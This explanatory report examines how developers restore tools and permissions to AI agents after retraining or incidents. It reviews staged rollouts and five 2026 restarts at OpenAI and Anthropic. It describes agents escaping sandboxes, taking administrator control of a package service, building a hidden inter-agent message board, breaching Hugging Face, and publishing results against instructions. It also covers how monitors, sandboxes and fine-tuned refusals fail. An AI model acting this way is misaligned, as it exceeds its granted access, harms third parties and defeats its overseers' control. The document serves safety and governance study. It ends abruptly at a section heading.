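# Returning tools and permissions to an AI model after it has been changed

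## Tools, permissions and the ways a model can change

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running a program, opening a web page or changing a file. Developers sometimes remove one of these abilities because they have changed the model and are no longer sure how it behaves, or because the agent did something it should not have. Someone must later decide whether to restore the ability. Suppose an agent that writes code has lost its network access. Its developer has since retrained the model, the new version does well on the usual tests, and the team that relied on the agent wants its network access back by Monday. Whether to grant the request depends a good deal on what the developer changed, which may include more than the model.

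### What an agent consists of

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI model as a program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It reserves "AI system" for models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights.

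Developers keep adjusting the weights after the main training. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Both methods produce a new checkpoint, and the developer mostly has to run it and observe its behavior to learn how it differs from the old one.

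A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it instructions, passes on its requests to use tools, and returns the results. Each request, known as a tool call, is output in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run or an address to fetch. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this loop with an expense claim. The agent transcribes business trip receipts and submits them, finds that the expense system has flagged a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and stops to ask whether it should look up the expense policy. It carries on once the user says yes. Without tools, it could read the receipts but not file them. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what its actions can affect.

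A tool call is only a proposal. Something outside the model has to carry it out, and can block it instead. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) devotes a whole layer of the harness to deciding when a proposed action may be carried out.

### Affordances and permissions

An affordance is anything a model can do beyond producing text. A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that determines which affordances the model may use and whether a person must approve their use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) illustrates the difference with a social media site. A system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. The playbook advises limiting every permission to the minimum the task needs, which is known in computer security as the principle of least privilege.

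The phrase "enforced outside the model" matters in that definition because a retrained model may follow the agent's instructions, such as one not to publish, more or less faithfully than its predecessor did. A rule in the surrounding software does not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, though it has limits.

Microsoft Azure's *Tool Access Policies*, a manual page for an agent that looks after cloud services, shows how the effect of a permission can depend on other settings. An administrator can set a tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny" for everybody. Ordinary users can only add "allow" rules for their own conversations. These rules never override an administrator's "deny", but they do override an "ask", so a user can skip the approval step. "Ask" also pauses for a person only when the agent runs in Review mode; in Autonomous mode the software approves the call automatically.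 Someone who returns a tool on "ask" and expects a person to review every use may be wrong from the first day, or become wrong when a colleague changes the mode.

For a concrete case, take a coding agent with five permissions:

1. read files
2. write files in a sandbox
3. run code
4. reach approved internet addresses
5. change the live product

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a workshop of about 140 experts at the US standards agency, sorts tools by whether they can only read, write within limits, or write freely, and by whether they work in trusted surroundings or untrusted ones, such as the open internet. Reading the company's own files is the easiest case, since it is read-only access in trusted surroundings. Writing in a sandbox is writing within limits. Running code is harder to classify because a program can do nearly anything the machine lets it do, so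 the sandbox has to set the limits. Internet access exposes the agent to text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Changing the live product is writing freely where customers will notice the effects. The workshop's participants also suggested asking whether an action is reversible. For example, restoring last week's code doesn't recover orders that customers abandoned in the meantime.

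Permissions also interact. An agent that can read files and access the internet can send those files elsewhere, which it could not do with either permission alone. Whether network access is safe therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

### Four things that can change

Anthropic lists four components of an agent (model, harness, tools and environment) and notes that behaviour depends on all of them working together. For decisions about returning access, a slightly different division is more useful: the model, the harness, the environment (tools, network and data) and the safeguards (permission rules, approval steps, filters and monitors). Much of the safeguard code sits inside the harness in practice, but safeguards are listed separately because a developer can loosen one without changing anything else. A modification is any change to the weights, instructions, harness, tools or safeguards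 that could alter what the system does.

A change to a model's weights can by itself determine whether an agent uses a privilege it does not need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) compares two runs of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, one from before RL training and one from after, with the same scenario, instructions and tools. Both agents began with the standard tool for updating a website's content, which returned an error and a note to try again in 120 seconds. The agent without RL training treated this as sufficient reason to use an administrator's override, while the RL-trained agent chose a different tool at the same step. This is a single pair of runs, so it does not show how often this happens.

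*SIA* (2026) defines the harness as every fixed part of an agent other than the weights, from the standing instructions to the code that routes tool calls. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changing the harness while leaving the weights unchanged is typically fast and reversible, and avoids the risk that new training wipes out old abilities. These changes can still have large effects. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of coding problems once engineers wrapped it in a loop that let it revise its work. Many agents also read their working rules from plain text files in the project folder, and editing such a file changes the agent's behaviour without any training, so an assurance that the model hasn't been changed does not mean the agent will behave as it did before.

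The environment is the part that developers control least. Anthropic observes that the same agent can reach different data on a laptop inside a company network than on somebody's phone, so the stakes differ too. For the coding agent, an approved internet address may start serving different content, or a colleague may copy customer records into a folder that used to hold only code. The read permission then covers more than it did when someone granted it, even though nobody decided to change anything.

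After an incident, developers tend to change several of these at once and then have trouble telling which change helped. Test results are also hard to attribute to a single part. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together, so a good score applies to that combination.

### Planned changes, incidents and restoration

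A developer may restrict a model's access because of a planned modification or an incident. In a planned modification, nothing has gone wrong, but the developer is about to swap in a new checkpoint and narrows the agent's permissions until it knows more about the new version. It uses the old version as a baseline to check whether the new one is at least as well behaved. After an incident, the developer needs an explanation of what happened, a change that addresses it, and some reason to think the explanation is right. This last requirement is easy to skip, because retraining can make the bad behaviour disappear from the tests even if the diagnosis is wrong. An incident usually leads to a modification as well, so the person deciding whether to restore access has to answer both sets of questions.

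Restoration means giving back a tool or permission that the developer withdrew, as opposed to granting it for the first time. After an incident, the record of failure counts against the agent, but it also gives the team at least one situation in which to test the new version. There is often leftover state as well. Liu's account of the harness includes conversation histories, saved sessions and memory that persist from one run to the next, and he warns that altered memory or rule files can shape an agent's later behaviour. Retraining doesn't remove any of this, so if the old coding agent left a script, a stored password or notes in its workspace, they will still be there when the new one starts work.

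Rollback is a return to an earlier version of the model or to an earlier, narrower set of permissions. Teams use it when a restoration goes badly, and it can be quick because it requires no new evidence.

The process is a cycle of withdrawing access, diagnosing the problem, modifying the model, verifying the change, restoring some access, monitoring the model, and then widening access or withdrawing it again. It might start when the coding agent, asked to repair a failing test, fetches an outside software package that nobody has reviewed and ships it to customers.

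The team withdraws the internet and live-product permissions, cancels the passwords that went with them, and then works out what went wrong. Anthropic's guide to testing agents distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The team needs to check both, because an agent can report a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. The model may have ignored an instruction. Alternatively, the instruction may have been ambiguous, the list of approved addresses may have been too broad, or a tired engineer may have approved the action after dozens of other requests that day. Each cause requires a different change, and only the first clearly calls for retraining.

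Next, the team verifies the changed system in the situation that went wrong and on the ordinary work it used to do well. Things can change between this check and the agent's return to work. The team then restores some permissions. A stage is a period in which the agent holds a fixed set of permissions under a fixed level of oversight, and a stage gate is the written condition that must hold before the next stage begins. The first stage here might return the internet permission on three internal projects, with a person approving every new package. The gate might be a month of this work without an unreviewed download. If the condition fails, the team withdraws the permission again and reopens the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle in which limited internal use of a model was followed by a pause, new tests, further training,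 added monitoring and then limited access again.

### How software engineers stage a rollout

Little of this is specific to AI. Companies that run large online services have long assumed that testing will miss some faults, and they introduce changes with that in mind.

The most cautious method is shadow running, which AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offers for machine-learning models. The service sends a copy of each live request to the new version and can log its answers for comparison, but returns only the old version's answers, so callers never see the new version's mistakes. Shadow running is harder with an agent that calls tools, because either its actions take effect and everything happens twice, or they don't and the agent gets no real result to react to, so its run drifts from what would have happened. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that when traffic is copied in a system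 that keeps state, the two versions can influence each other through whatever they share. Shadow running suits the coding agent's read permission well. Testing its permissions to write files and run code this way requires a separate sandbox with its own copy of the project. For the live product, shadow running can at most record what the agent proposed to do.

The next step is a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Engineers put the change into a small part of the service for a limited time and compare that part with the rest. In an example from Google, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests would cause a 20% overall failure rate if it went to everyone, but a rate of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, if it went to 5% of the traffic. An increase that small can be lost in normal variation, so engineers have to measure the canary group separately.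 *Canary Release* (2014) notes that some companies choose their own employees as the first group. If the new version seems to work well, engineers gradually increase its share of traffic, relying at first on obvious signals, such as crashes, and on subtler ones once the group is larger. If problems appear, they return the canary group to the old version.

Two of Google's cautions are quite relevant to agents. Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make each other's results harder to interpret, and running it for at least as long as one complete unit of work. Serving a web page takes a fraction of a second, but if an agent works on a task for three days, the canary has to last at least three days, and far longer to cover a representative sample of tasks.

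The 5% calculation also assumes that harm comes in small, countable units. Google acknowledges in a footnote that the calculation covers availability and leaves out events such as a data leak, which is harmful even if it happens only in the canary group. A canary may also miss rare failures. If an agent does something serious once in 10,000 sessions, a canary of 500 sessions has about a 5% chance of catching it. An agent's developer can therefore adjust both the share of users and the set of permissions, but only the permissions limit how much harm a single session can do.

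Rollback also needs adjusting, because in ordinary software it relies on the old version being safe. When an agent returns after an incident, the old version is often the one that misbehaved, so the team has to fall back on a narrower set of permissions instead.

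## Five restarts after incidents in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times withdrew access from models that had acted outside their limits, and later restored some of it. Five of these restarts have enough public documentation to compare what the developer withdrew, what it changed, what it checked, what it restored first and what happened next. The two companies wrote most of this documentation themselves, so it is probably slightly biased in their favor. It is still detailed, especially on the second restart, which failed within about a day.

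### A long-running model at OpenAI

The first case involves a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring and encountered problems. According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the task.

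In one incident, an OpenAI model was being tested on a task based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to share results only on OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked entrants to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour getting past its sandbox to do this. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, so taking away the model's access could not undo the release. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that an outside company was testing on the same contest.

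The company paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well as a run went on, so it trained this model to remember them for longer. It added trajectory monitoring, in which an automated reviewer follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done during a long session.

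Before restoring any access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access, some weeks before publishing its account on 20 July. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. When it wrote the account, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

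This is roughly how a restart should go, since the changes matched at least a partial diagnosis. It is harder to judge how reassuring the quiet weeks afterwards are, because OpenAI gives no figures for users, sessions or replays, and outsiders therefore cannot tell how rare a failure those weeks could have revealed. Much of the evidence that the model is behaving well also comes from the same monitor used to safeguard it.

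According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. On 20 July, the day it published its account of this first restart, OpenAI was discovering that agents in another part of the company had broken into a third party's systems during a test.

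### The package service and the restart that failed

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computer systems so that it knows which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, checks whether an agent can find a security flaw and build a working attack on it. The company ran this test without the filters that protect its public products, because they would hide what the model could do. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need extra software, they could reach an internal package service, which stores copies of common software for other machines to install.

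Late on 4 July this service stopped working under the load of agent activity. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service came online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. It blocked the weakness that the agents had used, limited the kinds of request an agent could send, and no longer gave workloads a shared password. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

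Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the restart had failed, and OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

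The work of 5 and 6 July looks like a competent repair of a package service. The team found a weakness, closed it, rebuilt the machine and told the vendor. Security teams routinely do this, and it usually works because the intruder is an outsider and the repaired system can go back to its ordinary users. In this case the intruders were the ordinary users, the agents being evaluated. Resuming the evaluations therefore gave the same kind of agent, with the same kind of task, access to the service again after its last known weakness had been fixed. Nothing in OpenAI's account of those days suggests that anyone tested whether the agents would look for another.

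On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach. It tried to get them through the package service but failed. A few days later, agents began leaving each other notes in the service asking for missing files, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had gained internet access through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that the rules forbade.

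A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. At least two groups inside the company had seen the wider behaviour, but the people handling the July incident lacked a proper picture of it, so their diagnosis of a compromised server was correct but incomplete.

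The repair also left the model unchanged. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a research model that had been in training while the old board and the old route to the internet existed. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning and actions recorded during that model's training and found that the model had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as one run went on. In some cases the scoring rule had rewarded this probing, and a new package service was unlikely to undo a tendency learned that way.

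OpenAI did not change the tasks either when it restarted the evaluations. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of them may be impossible. This group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If training has made an agent very persistent and it cannot solve its task as intended, it will spend much of its time on unintended methods.

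On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. They used it to regain administrator access without having to repeat the earlier agents' work.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios put this admission in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination is hard to call rare, because all three had appeared by mid-May in the company's own timeline. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but the company had already studied this incident closely,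 and the next one will probably look different.

### OpenAI after 19 July

This time OpenAI withdrew much more than the part that had failed. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym evaluations in progress, then blocked the test from running at all. It cut the research sandboxes off from the package service and at first blocked all their outbound connections. It later removed the service from that environment altogether. It also paused inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) for frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use a tool that might reach the internet. The coding agent from the previous section would have lost both of those permissions at once.

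By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind the breach and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and to models derived from it. Four days later it found another checkpoint from the same family that was in light use, and shut that down too. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began replacing the keys that protect them.

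This quarantine took longer than blocking a tool does. A permission usually lives in one place, but a checkpoint is a file, and researchers copy files and train new models from them. The last version turned up nine days after the company began its response. A developer that wants to restore access for one version of a model but not another first has to know where all the versions are. Locking the weights away, unlike deleting them, lets investigators run the model in a controlled setting to find out why it behaved as it did.

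In the weeks that followed, OpenAI put untrusted code in stronger sandboxes and added network controls so that compromising one workload would not be enough to reach the internet. It extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had played a smaller part in the breach. It also had its own teams and models attack the environments to test them.

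OpenAI restored code execution first, bringing back a more limited and secure version "fairly quickly". This order makes sense because research on agents can do very little without running programs, and a sandbox can contain a program much better than it can contain an internet connection. OpenAI then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide whether each could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others had to wait for further changes. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber evaluations. Reviewing each workload separately is slow, but a general permission to resume would have repeated the mistake of 7 July.

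On 7 August, while OpenAI was still restoring access after another model's misconduct, it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached what its safety framework calls a Critical level of cyber capability. This is roughly the ability to find and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. But because of Astra's test results and possible capabilities, the company paused every internal activity with it that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

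Many Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That priority is defensible, because the company needs evidence from safety research to decide what else to restore. But the Hugging Face breach also began in safety work, during a test meant to reveal dangerous capabilities, which the company ran with safeguards removed for that purpose. The label "safety" describes why people run a workload but gives little idea of what the model can reach while it runs. The priority seems sound only if such work has to meet the same security requirements as everything else, as OpenAI's post indicates it did.

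Training also resumed in stages. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced this on 18 August, the largest planned run was still on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study behaviour and check the safeguards, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Starting small limits the damage and yields evidence before the most expensive step, but OpenAI's findings point to a weakness in this approach. If probing becomes more common as a run goes on, a short run will look better than a long one, so good results from the small runs would need some margin to justify the largest one.

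The 18 August post gives no condition for resuming the largest run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. His first point is easy to support. A company can decide carefully each time and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether it resumed because the evidence was good or because the delay had become expensive. By September OpenAI was training its most capable models, and on 20 September it had a reason to stop again.

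### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three cases it found, in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. An outside company's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, so the models got online without breaking out. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a further case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

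Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused part of its RL training for several weeks. In RL, a model practises in "environments", each made up of a task, tools and a scoring rule. Anthropic stopped using the higher-risk environments with its unreleased models. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

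Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's security had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Once somebody got that wrong, there was no other safeguard. Anthropic therefore built a classifier to detect automatically when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it would have been useful in July whatever the model's reasons were.

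If a model loses reward each time the classifier catches it, training may teach the model to avoid being caught rather than to avoid the forbidden action. Anthropic modified the training version of the classifier to avoid creating that incentive. The problem is difficult, and Anthropic does not explain how it made the change.

The company also asked its testing partners to change how they write instructions. In the July cases, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic suspects that this led the model to doubt whether the systems it found were real. Partners should now tell the model not to use the internet, which still applies if the network turns out to be open. They should also confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, since unsolved tasks can cause trouble, as ExploitGym's did at OpenAI.

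Anthropic ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration faults that models had used, but none had led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. The result is reassuring about the past, although a transcript search can only find the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

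Internal cyber evaluations then restarted with the new measures, as did external ones for partners working under the new practices. Most RL training also resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready. These are among the clearest stage gates in the five cases because each ties a restriction to a specific piece of unfinished work.

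Anthropic had reasons to sort by environment. In an experiment described in the same post, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tried to get around monitoring, while the version from before that training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because another language model simulated all the tools and 80 bad environments in a row is far more than ordinary training contains. Still, the results make it plausible that flawed practice tasks contribute to dangerous behaviour, and therefore that the tasks need checking before training resumes.

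The quality of that checking depends on the people who do it. In April, well before these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. But it also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Several of August's gates rely on similar manual review. By August, Anthropic was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

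Anthropic's restart was uncomfortably similar to OpenAI's failed one, because Anthropic also resumed most of its work before it fully understood the behaviour. At the end of August its analysis was still under way. Its preliminary view was that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Unlike OpenAI, however, Anthropic kept some of the riskiest training closed and added a barrier that did not depend on having the right explanation. That seems a reasonable compromise when a full diagnosis may take months, provided the barrier works. When Anthropic later completed an assessment of the incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added new tests for the behaviour.

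### OpenAI's September pause and offline training

On 20 September an internal research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. The model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two months of security work had not prevented another escape, and the cause was again a wrong setting. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

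On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, as the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The article dates the escape to 2 September, apparently in error.

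OpenAI resumed training without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the cutoff as a response to a series of incidents. In the earlier restarts, OpenAI had tried to make a risky connection safer before restoring it. Withholding the connection is often easier to defend, because nobody has to show that the model will use it well.

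The July sandboxes had no direct connection, but agents got out through a service the sandboxes shared, so an offline environment has to do more than lack a direct connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes building an "offline world" with several overlapping layers of isolation. An agent in such an environment can use only the software and documents that the developer has put there.

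The company then had its strongest models attack these boundaries. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one, as well as new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Similar kinds of failure had led to the Hugging Face breach. It is much better to discover these flaws in a test than in training, but the successful escapes make it hard to believe that no others remain. In late October, three weeks after training had resumed, outside investigators reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

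Offline training may also worsen one of the causes of the earlier incidents. The agent of 8 May began probing because its task referred to files on the internet that it could not open. If a developer cuts the connection but keeps the old tasks, more of them will become unsolvable for the same reason. Someone has to copy in the missing material or remove the task, for thousands of tasks, and keep doing so as the training set changes.

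Cutting network access also leaves the weights unchanged. If a model has learned that probing its surroundings is rewarded, further training starts from that habit, online or offline. The developer can try to train the habit out, return to an earlier checkpoint, or begin a fresh run. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint in February 2026, discarding three days of work, when it noticed that a model in training had started to play to an imagined reviewer. Going back loses little work if the developer spots the behaviour early and can tell when it began. OpenAI's agents first wrote an unexpected file to the package service on 20 April, as far as the company knows, and OpenAI did not understand what was happening until July. After such a delay it is hard to tell which checkpoint is clean, so the case for a fresh run is stronger despite the cost. A fresh run carries over nothing the old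 model learned, but the new model can pick up the same habit if the tasks and scoring rules that taught it remain.

As of 18 November, OpenAI still described its safeguards as including training cut off from the internet. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order.

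### The five restarts compared

| Restart | Withdrawn | Changed | Checked | Returned, in order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model (reported 20 July) | Internal access | New tests, training on long runs, trajectory monitoring | Replay of earlier failures | Limited internal access | No serious circumvention in the first weeks |
| OpenAI's package service (5–7 July) | The service and agents' credentials | Rebuilt service, no shared password, narrower requests | Little beyond the service itself | The service, then cyber evaluations a day later | Internet access by 8 July; Hugging Face breach on 11–13 July |
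| OpenAI after 19 July | Code and internet tools in research, the research models' weights, two weeks of RL | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Each workload separately; attacks on its own environments | Limited code execution, then single workloads, with safety work moved first; largest run still on hold on 18 August | New escape on 20 September |
| Anthropic (reported 31 August) | Cyber evaluations, higher-risk RL environments | Real-time blocking, stronger sandboxes, rules for partners | Transcripts of recent evaluations | Cyber evaluations and most RL; some high-risk environments still closed | Later assessment found that pre-release tests had given no warning |
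| OpenAI after 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Offline training, overlapping layers of isolation | Attacks by its own strongest models, which found escape routes | RL and internal inference on 1 October, without internet access in training | Training still offline in November |

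## Which earlier test results survive a modification

In each of the five restarts, the system differed from the one the developer had withdrawn. The developers had test results for the earlier systems, and because repeating every test takes time and money, someone has to decide which of those results still apply.

An engineer needs to decide separately whether each earlier test result survives a modification, because different results depend on different parts of the system. Deciding whether it is "still the same model", or whether the modification is substantial in a lawyer's sense, doesn't settle this. Suppose the developer of the coding agent has shown that its sandbox blocks a fixed set of outgoing connections. That result depends on the sandbox, so it survives a round of fine-tuning. The finding that the agent asks before it adds a new software package depends on almost every part of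 the system, so almost any change puts it in doubt.

Which results survive also depends on whether the model was tested with its safeguards in place. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need tests both with and without safeguards, and that either alone is misleading. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm the model could help with, and tests with them show how well refusal training and filters work. If a developer changes only a filter, the results without safeguards still apply, but those with safeguards no longer do. Retraining that makes the model more capable can invalidate both.

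For six common kinds of change, these are reasonable starting assumptions:

| Change | Earlier results that lapse | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | How often the agent takes careless or forbidden actions | What the permissions block |
| New harness | What the agent can do, especially any reassuring failure | Tests of the bare model in chat |
| Light fine-tuning | Refusals, caution and honesty, even on subjects far from the training data | Tests of the sandbox and permissions |
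| Further RL | Both behaviour and ability | Tests of the sandbox against a fixed list of attacks |
| Compression of the weights | Refusals and other behaviour | General quality, if the compression is mild |
| Changed monitor | Detection rates, and any test that ran with the old monitor active | The agent's behaviour with the monitor off |

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Many agents draw on a library of "skills", reusable written instructions for jobs such as uploading a file or recovering from an error. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three agent benchmarks with and without such skills, keeping the weights, standing instructions, tools and permissions fixed. None of the skills contained anything harmful. They raised success on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised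 the share of harmful requests on which the agent carried out at least one unsafe action by the same amount. In one example, the agent refused to microwave a phone without the skills but did so once it had them.

The run-by-run comparison is more useful for judging whether old test results still hold. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe, the agent never finished the harmful task, so a test that scored only completed tasks would have missed them. The content of the skills mattered too. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs when the skills matched the request, 43.4% when the researchers picked skills at random, and 39.1% when they substituted unrelated text of the same length. All the requests were harmful, so an agent that handles only its own company's work may be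 affected less. Still, adding a page of helpful instructions probably invalidates the old results on unsafe actions.

Changing a single setting can have a similar effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The weights did not change, but the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose at all four model sizes. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the increase in the largest could be chance.

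A new harness can also invalidate results about ability. Developers sometimes grant a tool or permission because the agent failed a test of a dangerous skill, but a poor harness may have caused the failure. GPT-3.5's score on coding problems nearly doubled when engineers let it revise its own work. Results from chat tests of the model alone still hold under a new harness, but they were already weak evidence about the agent.

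### Fine-tuning and lost refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the best-known evidence on changed weights, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction-following data and then gave them 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate stayed around 20%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

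These are old models, and the size of the loss depends on the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises later work in which researchers picked out harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that fine-tuning on them degrades safety. A person reading those examples would see nothing wrong with them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A developer therefore can't clear a modification just by inspecting the training data.

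### Emergent misalignment

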